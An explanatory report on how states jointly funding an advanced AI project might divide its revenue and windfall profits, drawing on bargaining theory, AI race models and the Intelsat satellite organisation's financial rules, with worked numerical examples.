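# Sharing the revenue and windfall gains of a jointly developed advanced AI system

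## What a joint AI project would have to divide

A joint AI project is an organisation that several states fund, own and run to develop an advanced AI system. Many proposals call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. If customers paid to use the system, the project would have an income, and the states would need a rule for dividing it among themselves and perhaps with others. The income might never come, or it might grow to a noticeable fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The most ambitious proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people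 can.

As of December 2026, no joint AI project pays income to states. Bostrom (2025) noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international body ran a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as the public knew, no national government did either. Seven states launched the newest venture, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It will be a non-profit laboratory, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reported that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Evidence about how to divide the money therefore has to come from theory, treaty organisations in other industries, unimplemented plans and AI companies.

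States would pool their money mainly because of the cost of computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares a joint AI project with CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, whose fixed costs exceed the budgets of universities and some countries. Forethought's note projects from the growth in computing that the largest training run will cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. None of the three scientific projects exists to make a profit, so the comparison explains why states might share the costs but gives little help with dividing the earnings.

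### How the project could earn money

The most direct source of income is paid access. The project keeps the trained model on its own computers, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API) and pay for what they use. Sastry and colleagues suggest offering such access to customers in all the participating countries. Forethought also proposes selling restricted access to countries outside the project that agree not to train frontier models.

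A licence goes further by handing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a company or public agency in each member country, which then sells access at home or adapts the model to particular uses. The project would earn licence fees without having to serve every customer itself. But Sastry and colleagues call the safe transfer of weights an extremely challenging problem, because each licensee gives thieves another place to steal them from. A project that feared theft would have to rely on paid access, and would then bear the whole cost of running the model.

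Renting out idle computing power would be a smaller source of revenue for a joint project. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the operator of a public reserve of AI chips could recover part of the purchase price by leasing capacity for graphics or less risky AI work. A joint project would have to lease its idle machines promptly, since chips lose value as better ones appear.

The last source is a stake in companies spun out of the research. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported that the planners of the European laboratory wanted it to enable such spin-outs. A stake may bring in nothing for years and then a large sum at once, when a spin-out pays a dividend or the project sells its holding. The project gets a stake only if the founding documents or a contract reserve one, even when it helped the company start.

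A project may also choose not to charge for access. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the European Commission selected the EUROPA consortium in June 2026 to build a large model covering all 24 official EU languages, and that the consortium will make the model openly available. Businesses and public bodies across the EU can benefit from it, but there is no access fee to divide.

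### An example project

Later sections apply each rule for dividing money to a hypothetical project with three members and three possible outcomes. Members A, B and C invest 50, 30 and 20 billion dollars, so their investment shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The project either fails and earns nothing, earns 30 billion dollars a year in distributable profit, or earns 3 trillion a year. The middle outcome is a yearly return of 30 percent on the capital, which is very good but within ordinary business experience. The largest outcome is a windfall, in which the project earns back the members' entire investment every twelve days and its yearly profit is between 2 and 3 percent of gross world product at today's level.

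Distributable profit is what remains of revenue after running costs, reserves and the repayment of capital. Suppose that in the middle outcome customers pay the project 75 billion dollars in a given year. Staff, electricity and replacement chips cost 30 billion, the managers set aside 5 billion as a reserve, and the members get back 10 billion of the capital they put in. That leaves 30 billion to divide. A country promised 5 percent of revenue by treaty would be owed 3.75 billion that year, compared with 1.5 billion if the treaty promised 5 percent of distributable profit.

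The second promise is also easier to weaken. Whoever sets the size of the reserve controls how much profit the project reports, and a project that is always saving for a larger training run could report very little. Partners who agree on how to divide profit therefore also need to agree on a rule for reserves.

### Gains that never reach the profit line

Shares can grow in value while the project pays out nothing. In a comment on the LessWrong page for *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader recalled declining to invest in the AI company Anthropic when its first funding round valued it at 1 billion dollars. By the time of the comment, the company was planning a round at 170 billion. An early investor would have become much richer on paper without receiving any dividends, though by less than 170 times, because each later round issues new shares that dilute the old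 ones. A private investor can turn such a gain into cash by selling, but a state that holds a share in a treaty organisation may have no one to sell to. If the treaty forbids transfers, the state can benefit from the share's growth only through the dividends or exit payment it eventually receives.

The wider economic gain is larger still and harder to trace. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, put forward AI projects that the French presidency said could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. This is a promoter's forecast of output across the whole economy, which includes wages, other firms' profits and the taxes on both. A joint project would not receive that gain as revenue, so a dividend rule could not distribute it.

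Some of this wider gain reaches governments anyway. Bostrom points out that governments would tax part of the AI sector's profits, where the companies are based and where their shareholders live, and that competition among several AI developers would eliminate much of the profit. In that case customers would benefit from lower prices. A member state with many businesses that use AI could do well from a joint project even if it never paid a dividend.

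The project's prices therefore also divide money. If the example project cut its prices enough to save existing customers 10 billion dollars a year, and sold no more than before, its distributable profit would fall from 30 billion to 20 billion and the customers would keep the other 10 billion, whatever country they were in. Member A, with half the shares, would lose 5 billion in potential dividends, but it would still gain overall if its own firms and ministries accounted for most of the use. C would want prices kept high if it invested only for the return and hardly used the system. Members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, had an interest in both low prices and high profits because they paid charges for use and received returns on their capital, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts.

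### Four rules and one payment order

Proposals for dividing the money that reaches the accounts draw on four rules. The simplest is a dividend by investment share, which gives each member a percentage of distributable profit equal to its percentage of the capital. In the example, A, B and C would receive 15, 9 and 6 billion dollars a year in the middle outcome, and 1,500, 900 and 600 billion in the largest. Votes can be divided differently. Bostrom describes share classes with equal rights to profit but very unequal voting power.

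A reinvestment mandate keeps earnings in the project or commits them to a stated purpose, such as safety research or cheaper access. Members receive no cash from those earnings and benefit only through the project's growth, its services or the wider economy.

Part of the money could go to states that never joined the project. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists three motives that advocates give for spreading AI's benefits abroad: inclusive growth and sustainable development, technological self-determination in low- and middle-income countries, and geopolitical aims such as partnerships on AI governance. Sastry and colleagues add two arguments that everyone deserves a share: everyone bears some of the risk of AI development, and humanity as a whole wrote the data used to train the models. They also note that many international agreements work more like purchases,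 in which one side pays for something the other holds. Forethought's proposal works this way, since outside countries would qualify for a fraction of the profits by not attacking members and not doing large training runs without permission. Such a payment can stop if a country breaks these terms, but one justified by shared risk or shared data has no such condition. One way to fix the amount is a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away a rising share of profits once they pass set fractions of gross world product.

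A return cap limits what an investor may receive, either to a multiple of the investment or to a yearly rate. The LessWrong reader who had turned down Anthropic gave a reason for a cap when objecting, on grounds of fairness and incentives, to a plan that could give founders and early investors extremely high returns or even outsized ownership of the future. The treaty has to specify separately who receives any money above the cap.

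The four rules can all operate at once if the treaty sets a payment order, a fixed sequence in which the project applies its revenue to costs, reserves, repayment of capital and returns. Public funds already use a similar structure. The European Union's InvestAI fund for large AI computing centres combines public and private money in layers with different levels of risk and return, and the EU budget reduces the risk for the other investors, according to RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025). Such funds usually have the public layer absorb losses first. A joint project could protect a small member in the same way, by repaying its capital before that of a large one. If the project failed and only the resale value of the chips was left to divide, this protection would be the only part of the payment order that still had any effect.

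Suppose the example project's treaty gives non-members the first 10 percent of the profit left after costs, reserves and capital repayment, and reinvests another 20 percent. Members then receive dividends in proportion to their investments, up to 30 percent of each investment per year. Any profit above that cap goes to non-members.

| Yearly payment, billions of dollars | Failure | 30 billion profit | 3 trillion profit |
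|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members, first 10 percent | 0 | 3 | 300 |
| Reinvested, 20 percent | 0 | 6 | 600 |
| Dividend to A | 0 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Dividend to B | 0 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Dividend to C | 0 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Non-members, everything above the cap | 0 | 0 | 2,070 |

Profit rises a hundredfold between the last two columns, but A's dividend rises by less than half. The cap has no effect in the middle outcome and matters more than any other term in the largest. A payment's place in the sequence can also matter more than its percentage. If the treaty dropped the first 10 percent and left non-members only the money above the cap, they would still receive 2,370 billion in the largest outcome, but they would receive nothing in the middle one, where the members would take 24 billion. A poor country that doubted that the windfall would come would therefore do better to bargain for a small share near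 the start of the sequence than for a large share near the end.

A, B and C may not invest on these terms if the project is likely to fail. Together they could lose 100 billion dollars, and the cap limits their dividends to 30 billion dollars a year however well the project does.

### When to settle the rule

Before the project starts, nobody knows which column of the table will apply. A finance ministry that thinks the 3-trillion outcome is fantasy will sign away everything above the cap without much thought, while one that takes it seriously will fight over it, so the members may disagree about what is at stake. A ministry must also defend a 50-billion-dollar outlay to its legislature with no credible estimate of the return. Forethought sees the large stakes as an advantage, because states find it easier to agree when even a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount. This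 is a good reason to expect states to join, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree on the percentages, since each additional point would also be worth an enormous amount.

Waiting removes the uncertainty, but every member can then work out what a proposed change would cost it, and those that would lose have a strong reason to block it. Once the example project earns 3 trillion dollars a year, one percentage point of distributable profit is worth 30 billion dollars a year, as much as B invested in total. By then, the member that hosts the data centres may also be able to do without the others.

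Negotiators have sometimes signed temporary terms and left the harder, permanent ones for later. Intelsat's founders did this in 1964, when all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project takes the same approach, with final arrangements due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This lets the project start quickly. But if AGI did arrive before 2045, the parties would negotiate the final terms after they had begun to see how large the returns were. A United States whose lead was growing might then be less willing to trade away later influence, as Forethought's own study of Intelsat acknowledges.

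A payment order with a cap or a rising scale partly avoids the problem, because the members can agree in advance what happens in each outcome without agreeing on how likely each one is. They would still have to trust one another not to reopen the terms once they knew the outcome.

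## How theory would set the shares

A member's outside option, meaning what it could earn without an agreement, largely determines how much it can demand in the negotiations. In its ordinary year, the example project earns 30 billion dollars. Suppose A already has a strong AI industry and could earn 15 billion a year alone. It could earn 20 billion with B, and 22.5 billion with C, which invests less than B but makes equipment that chip factories need. Without A, B and C could earn nothing, even together.

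### Bargaining over 30 billion dollars

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each member the average amount it adds to the group's profit. That amount is the rise in profit when the member joins, assuming members join one at a time, and the average covers every order in which they could join.

| Order of joining | Added by A, billions | Added by B | Added by C |
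|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 22.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 22.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The members receive the whole profit, those that contribute equally receive equal amounts, and a member that never adds anything receives nothing. Dividing two sources of income separately or together also gives each member the same total, so nobody could gain by moving licence fees from one account to another.

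John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 measures each member's gain only against its fallback, which is what it would have if the talks failed altogether. The solution is the division that maximises the product of these gains. A's fallback is 15 billion and the others have none, so the product is (a − 15) × b × c, where a, b and c are the three payments in billions and add up to 30. It is largest when the three gains are equal. Agreement creates 15 billion of extra profit, so each member gains 5 billion and the payments are 20, 5 and 5 billion.

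A does better under the Shapley value because that calculation also counts what A could earn with a single partner. If A could earn no more with one partner than alone, the two methods would give the same answer.

A division is in the core if no member or group of members could earn more by leaving. Here A must receive at least 15 billion, A and B together at least 20 billion, and A and C together at least 22.5 billion. B can therefore receive at most 7.5 billion and C at most 10 billion.

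| Division of 30 billion dollars | A | B | C | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Nash solution | 20 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Investment shares | 15 | 9 | 6 | No |

Under investment shares, A receives what it could earn alone, so it gains nothing by joining. A and C together receive 21 billion, but could earn 1.5 billion more without B. B supplies 30 percent of the capital, but adding it to A and C raises total profit by only 7.5 billion. The example treaty's payment order would make joining even less attractive to A by cutting its dividend to 10.5 billion.

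B's finance ministry would in turn object to the Shapley value, because B would earn 11 percent a year on its money while A earned 44 percent, even though both would lose their whole investment if the project failed. A would answer that B's money is easier to replace than A's engineers.

As a compromise, the members could, for example, credit A with another 50 billion dollars for its models and staff. Dividends by investment share would then come to 20, 6 and 4 billion, a split that is in the core. But the members would have to agree on what the models and staff were worth, and A would have an incentive to exaggerate. Cash contributions are much easier to check, which is a good practical argument for ordinary investment shares even when they fail the test.

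The results also depend on A's lead. If A lost it and no member could earn anything unless all three took part, both the Shapley value and the Nash solution would give each member 10 billion. B and C would therefore prefer to negotiate after A had lost its lead, and A would prefer to negotiate while it was still ahead.

### Why a small share might be enough

These calculations treat an extra billion dollars as equally valuable to every member, however much it already has. That is reasonable for sums that are small compared with a national budget, but less so for a windfall. A government would spend its first 100 billion on what it most wanted and its tenth 100 billion on something less urgent. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that most actors value additional wealth less as they grow richer, and nobody knows who will build superintelligent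 AI, so actors would generally benefit from adopting an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains.

Suppose a country with a national income of 1 trillion dollars has a one-in-ten chance of winning an entire windfall of 3 trillion a year, and will otherwise get nothing. If it valued every dollar equally, it would give up that chance only for a guaranteed share of at least 10 percent. If instead each doubling of income is worth the same amount to it, as economists often assume, it would accept about 5 percent. For a windfall of 30 trillion a year it would accept 1.4 percent, and for 300 trillion about a quarter of one percent. The guaranteed payment still grows, from about 150 billion dollars a year to about 770 billion, but the shrinking percentages make it easier to satisfy many countries at once.

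Giving also becomes less of a sacrifice for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone 40,000 dollars a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger. They think whether a very rich state gave anything would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1 or 10 percent. The example project's largest outcome, 3 trillion dollars, is far smaller. Divided among everyone alive, it comes to less than 400 dollars each, so the difference between giving 1 and 10 percent would still matter a great deal to poor countries.

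A state that cares about its rank may refuse a small share however large the total. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Suppose two states divide a windfall and value the money by the same formula. With a coefficient of 0.5, a state that received less than a third of the money would be worse off than with no windfall, and a larger windfall divided the same way would leave it even worse off. With a coefficient of 1, it would need at least half to avoid being worse off.

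Most pairs of countries are not rivals of this kind. Belgium could probably accept 1 percent while the Netherlands received 3, but the United States and China would find that gap much harder to accept, partly because money can pay for weapons. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the value of additional power diminishes too, since most people would prefer certain control of their own life to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. That is plausible for individuals, but a government that fears attack may need more power than its rival to feel safe.

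### Shared gains and the incentive to race

A country deciding whether to accept a share would compare it with what it might win by developing advanced AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n competing teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

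When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety (s) raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. Teams are less cautious when there are more of them or when enmity is greater. They are more cautious when μ is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

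With three teams and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent at full enmity and 33 percent when e is 0.5. These figures rise to 75 and 63 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 75 and 53 percent if every team knows all three capabilities. The model is too simple to forecast the actual risk, but it shows why developers could be more careful if they had less to lose by losing the race.

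A promise to share the gains would work like a reduction in enmity (e), although the model contains no payments between teams. If teams cared only about money and valued each dollar equally, the winner would have to keep half the prize and give a quarter to each of two losers to lower e from 1 to 0.5. Smaller payments would be enough if each additional dollar quickly became less valuable. A joint project would also reduce the number of teams. If two of the three merged, the chance of disaster at full enmity would fall from 67 to 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers for this reason, though they found that extra teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

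A more pessimistic model suggests that the loser's share would have to be very large. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that could deploy AGI at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π and then produces value V, of which the country that deploys second receives a share S. If the AI is unsafe, each country suffers damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

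- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Leading is better once the prize, V, exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, has an even chance of being safe, and would do $1 trillion of damage to each country if it went wrong. With no sharing, each country would rather lead once the prize exceeds $200 billion, but the leader expects to lose money unless the prize exceeds $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

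Giving the follower 25 percent raises the lower threshold from 200 to 400 billion, so sharing delays deployment. But the dangerous range disappears only when the follower receives about 45 percent, the share at which Tan's two thresholds are equal. This share gets closer to half as the damage increases.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway if a country waits. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on countries that have not yet started racing, where mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that danger deters racing, since in its model low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. In a treaty, a modest profit share might therefore be enough to keep countries out of a race, but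 it would probably be too little to stop one that had already begun.

Some reasons for racing have little to do with money. In an extension of Tan's model, each country believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, which gives it another reason to go first. That reason grows with the damage a disaster would do, and a share of the rival's profits does not remove it. Countries must also trust the winner's promise to pay, and a country that expects the winner to dominate it has little reason to do so.

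What the leader shares matters too. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns, citing work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, that sharing AI technology can bring a lagging country close enough to the lead that it decides to compete. Cash has this effect more slowly, but the country could still spend it on chips, so a payment meant to prevent a race would need to come with monitoring.

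### What outsiders could claim

A country that adds nothing to the project's profit has a Shapley value of zero. If it also cannot build advanced AI, it cannot threaten to race, so its claim to a share would have to be moral. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them. They base this on five arguments taken together.

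Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the human rights to food, health care, shelter and education. Technology may be necessary to secure these rights, or at least the best feasible way to do so. They concede that most ordinary uses of AI do not yet meet the stricter test of necessity. They also accept that, on one common view, the duty falls first on states rather than developers, and that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. The point about states has less force against a joint project, because states own it. The limit on the claim helps negotiators because it suggests a size for the payment. About one person in ten lives on less than 3 dollars a day. If their average shortfall were 1 dollar a day, closing it would cost about 300 billion dollars a year. That is ten times the example project's profit in the ordinary year and a tenth of its profit in the largest outcome.

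Their argument from beneficence, that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, has no such limit. One objection is that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the possible gains, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. Their reply is much more convincing for a windfall than for an ordinary year's profit. Members that have risked 100 billion dollars may reasonably resist giving away part of a 30-billion profit, but they would still be extremely rich after giving away a tenth of 3 trillion. The argument therefore supports giving away a percentage that rises with profits.

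The next argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and did nothing to cause the difference. Critics can accept that this is unfair but deny that it gives anyone else a duty to act. They can also ask why the remedy should come from AI rather than from wealth in general. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology has an unusually large influence on people's opportunities and that transfers from other sources are not happening. This is a good reason for an AI project to help, but it would apply equally to a rich state's oil revenues. It supports more redistribution by rich countries without showing that an AI treaty should arrange it.

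The argument from knowledge is more specific to AI. Developers draw on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the present work of teachers, miners, taxpayers and people who put data online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who profit from this common effort should give something back. They consider Robert Nozick's objection that people owe no enforceable debt for benefits they never asked for, and reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge and use it on an industrial scale.

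A harder problem is that people have contributed very unequally. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that since nobody can measure each contribution, the best practical course is to spread the benefits to everyone. But negotiators would not need exact measurements to know that some countries have supplied far more research and data than others. If shares were based on contribution alone, the largest payments could go to countries that are already rich. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more, and that the claim to a share may not extend to everyone unless humanity also owns some of the natural resources in common.

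Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument starts from the rules of the world economy. International trade and finance involve cooperation on a huge scale, enforce rules with sanctions, and shape people's lives without their consent. Many philosophers think institutions with these features must meet standards of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that current ones fail, for example when trade rules protect industries in rich countries and harm poor ones. They accept that the main responsibility may lie with wealthy states and those that benefit most, rather than with developers.

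A payment to non-members based on this argument should come mostly from the dividends of the richest members. If a treaty instead took the money from profit before dividends, every member would contribute in proportion to its investment. That would be unfair to C if C were a middle-income country that had itself lost out under the same trade rules.

All five arguments support giving outsiders something, but they differ on who should receive the money. The rights argument favours the poorest, and only until their needs are met, while the knowledge argument favours contributors wherever they live. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave the amount and the method open, so states that accepted their conclusion could still disagree about almost everything a treaty has to specify.

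### Payment for bearing risk

Sastry and colleagues briefly mention the idea that people who share the risks of AI should share its benefits. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues defend it more fully. They describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everyone else if superintelligence destroyed humanity, and they argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefits if all goes well. More generally, they propose that policymakers consider compensating people for being exposed to a danger, particularly when those people could not be compensated after the harm because they would be dead.

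This argument applies to everyone, regardless of how poor they are or what they contributed. Compensation could also be very expensive. Suppose a project exposed 8 billion people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and the average person would accept that risk for 1,000 dollars. Compensation would total 8 trillion dollars, nearly three years of the example project's entire profit in its largest outcome. Paying each person the amount they would accept would also give less to the poor, who usually accept less money for the same risk. An equal payment per person avoids this.

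Compensation for risk should also come early in the payment order, or even from the members' original capital, because people face the danger while the project is developing and testing its systems, whether or not it ever earns a profit. A share of a distant windfall would pay them nothing if the project failed commercially.

The members could answer that they owe nothing because their project reduced risk by replacing a more dangerous race. This answer is strong if the race would otherwise have happened, but every developer has an incentive to say that it would have. Compensation also does not amount to consent. Someone may refuse to have their life put at risk for any amount of money, and a payment does not give them a say in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for benefits to others could discourage useful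 work.

### What the members could reply

The members' most direct claim is that they did the work and took the financial risk. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement, but the same article also protects authors' material interests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that effort, skill and large contributions can justify larger returns, and reject only a claim to keep all the benefits. The Shapley value is one measure of contribution, but it credits A with everything A brings, including researchers trained abroad and ideas that others published. It measures how much the project needs A, so it may give A a larger share than A deserves.

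The claim about incentives is easier to put into numbers. If the promised returns are too low, the members will not invest and there will be nothing to share. In the ordinary year A and C could earn 22.5 billion without B, so the project can give outsiders at most 7.5 billion of its 30-billion profit before A and C would do better by leaving. At that limit B would receive nothing, so in practice the payment would have to be smaller. The limit would be higher if A and C still had to make the payment after leaving. A general tax on AI profits could therefore raise more for outsiders than a promise that binds only one project, if every country where AI companies operate imposed it.

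Governments may also claim a duty to put their own citizens first. Taxpayers in A, B and C, some of them poor, would bear the losses if the project failed. This is a good reason to repay the members' capital before paying outsiders, and perhaps to give members most of an ordinary profit. It is a weaker reason for keeping nearly all of a windfall, when a small percentage could do far more good abroad than at home. It also has little force against a claim based on risk, because a government that may help its own citizens more than foreigners is still not entitled to endanger foreigners for its citizens' benefit.

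### Money, access or resources

A country that accepted a duty to share would still have to choose a form of sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three: sharing the resources used to build AI, such as chips, data and training; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the financial proceeds. The development, self-determination and geopolitical motives for sharing often favour different forms.

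Sharing resources does most for self-determination, because it lets a country build systems that suit its own needs. But resources are scarce and need to be provided together, since chips are of limited use without skilled staff. Sharing access to AI spares the recipient the cost of development, but using it can still be expensive. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access. Access also creates dependence, because a foreign supplier can threaten to withdraw a system that a country's hospitals and ministries rely on. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise starts from the problem that countries develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power.

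Attaching conditions to benefits can serve one motive for sharing at the expense of another. A leading state might offer access to countries that accept safety standards or support its export controls. The offer could make an agreement on AI risks more attractive, but recipients would lose some of the independence that sharing was meant to promote if they had to accept foreign monitoring or avoid developing competing models.

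Cash gives recipients the most choice, as they can spend it on electricity or schools if these would help more than AI. But paying governments risks corruption and political interference, while paying individuals directly means that outsiders decide how to distribute large sums inside another country. The study also considers a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, so that payments would grow with the industry's profits.

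Any of these schemes could prove unnecessary if competition makes AI cheap everywhere, or impossible if rich countries refuse to pay. The record of foreign aid makes refusal a serious possibility. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income. A joint project could avoid part of this problem by paying non-members directly from its revenue, so that the money never entered the members' national budgets. Their legislatures would then have to approve the treaty once, rather than vote for the payment every year.

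## Satellite organisations that paid members by investment share

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint AI project that makes money. Until 2001, its members jointly owned a new technology, sold access to it around the world and divided the income. Forethought has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" but left the sharing of its benefits to future work. Intelsat itself had detailed financial rules that limited what investors could earn. If the satellites had produced a windfall, customers would have received most of it through lower charges.

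### From interim terms to a permanent treaty

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. The American member was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had provided for in a 1962 law. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares to the public, and it managed the satellites for the first 15 years. Members received service, a return on their capital and free access to the technology. Firms from each member country could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality.

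Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, this gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at the start, and the terms guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. The most important decisions also needed 12.5 percent of the votes to come from other members, so the United States could not make them without some European support.

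Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the resulting treaty took effect in February 1973. It transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. A second document, the Operating Agreement, covered the finances. Each country could sign it directly or choose a telecommunications company or agency to sign, and whoever signed supplied the capital and received the return. COMSAT signed for the United States, so the American return went to COMSAT and its private shareholders. The US government had put no money into the company, according to its annual report for 1993, *Form 10-K* (1994).

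### Shares that followed use

Article 6 of Intelsat's Operating Agreement, in the text published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all members' use of the satellites. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed for the previous six months. It recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left.

Even a member that did not use the system had to hold a share of 0.05 percent, which almost any country could afford. At the end of 1993, Intelsat's owners' equity (the book value of its assets minus its debts) was about 1,687 million dollars, so the smallest share represented about 840,000 dollars. Intelsat had 131 member countries by then. COMSAT was still the largest investor, but its share had fallen to 20.2 percent by March 1994.

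Linking ownership to use removes much of the conflict over prices between heavy users and investors. Suppose the example project raises its total charges by 10 billion dollars a year without losing any business, and all its customers are in member countries. A member that owns a fraction *o* of the project and accounts for a fraction *u* of its use receives 10 × *o* billion more in profit and pays 10 × *u* billion more in charges, so its net gain is 10 × (*o* − *u*) billion. If the two fractions are equal, the extra profit and the extra charges cancel out. If A owned 50 percent but accounted for 40 percent of the use, it would gain 1 billion a year at the expense of B and C. Intelsat's yearly recalculation kept the two fractions close.

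A member's investment share did not always match its share of use. A member whose use had grown could ask to keep a smaller investment share than the formula gave it, if others agreed to take the rest. COMSAT historically owned more of Intelsat than its use required, according to Johnson (1988) in *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, a study for the US State Department. It therefore had more reason than most members to want high returns.

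Changes in the shares also affected who governed, because a member or group of members needed a minimum share to sit on the board. A paper in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) warned that frequent changes in the board's membership would make it less effective. The final agreement allowed the financial shares to change several times a year but updated the board's votes only once a year, at the members' annual meeting. The members amended Article 6 in 1995 and 1996, as the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus (1998) records.

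Use of a jointly developed AI system would be harder to assign to countries than use of satellites was. A satellite circuit ended at an earth station in a known place, whereas a multinational company can buy AI access for its staff everywhere through one subsidiary. If that subsidiary were in country C, C's investment share would rise even though most of the use was elsewhere. The treaty would need a rule for locating use, much as tax authorities need rules for locating profits.

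### What happened to a year's revenue

Article 8 set the order in which Intelsat used its revenue. Running costs came first, followed by whatever operating funds the board considered necessary, repayment of the members' capital as the satellites depreciated, and any money due to former members. The rest went to the current members in proportion to their investment shares, as "compensation for use of capital", Intelsat's term for the return on their investment.

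The board also set a target rate for this return, which had to be "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets" plus an allowance for risk. It set the charges for using the satellites so that revenue would cover costs, the repayment of capital and this return.

Suppose the example project adopts these rules with a rate of 14 percent, the target Johnson reports for 1988. It takes in 67 billion dollars in its ordinary year and 3,037 billion in a windfall year, with the same costs in both.

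| Billions of dollars | Ordinary year | Windfall year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67 | 3,037 |
| Running costs | 15 | 15 |
| Operating funds | 2 | 2 |
| Repayment of capital | 20 | 20 |
| Balance left for members | 30 | 3,000 |
| Return due at 14 percent | 14 | 14 |
| Excess over the return due | 16 | 2,986 |

The members are due a 14 percent return on the 100 billion they invested, which is 7 billion for A, 4.2 billion for B and 2.8 billion for C. Intelsat calculated the return monthly on the value of its assets after depreciation and debts, so the exact figure would be slightly lower as the project repaid capital during the year.

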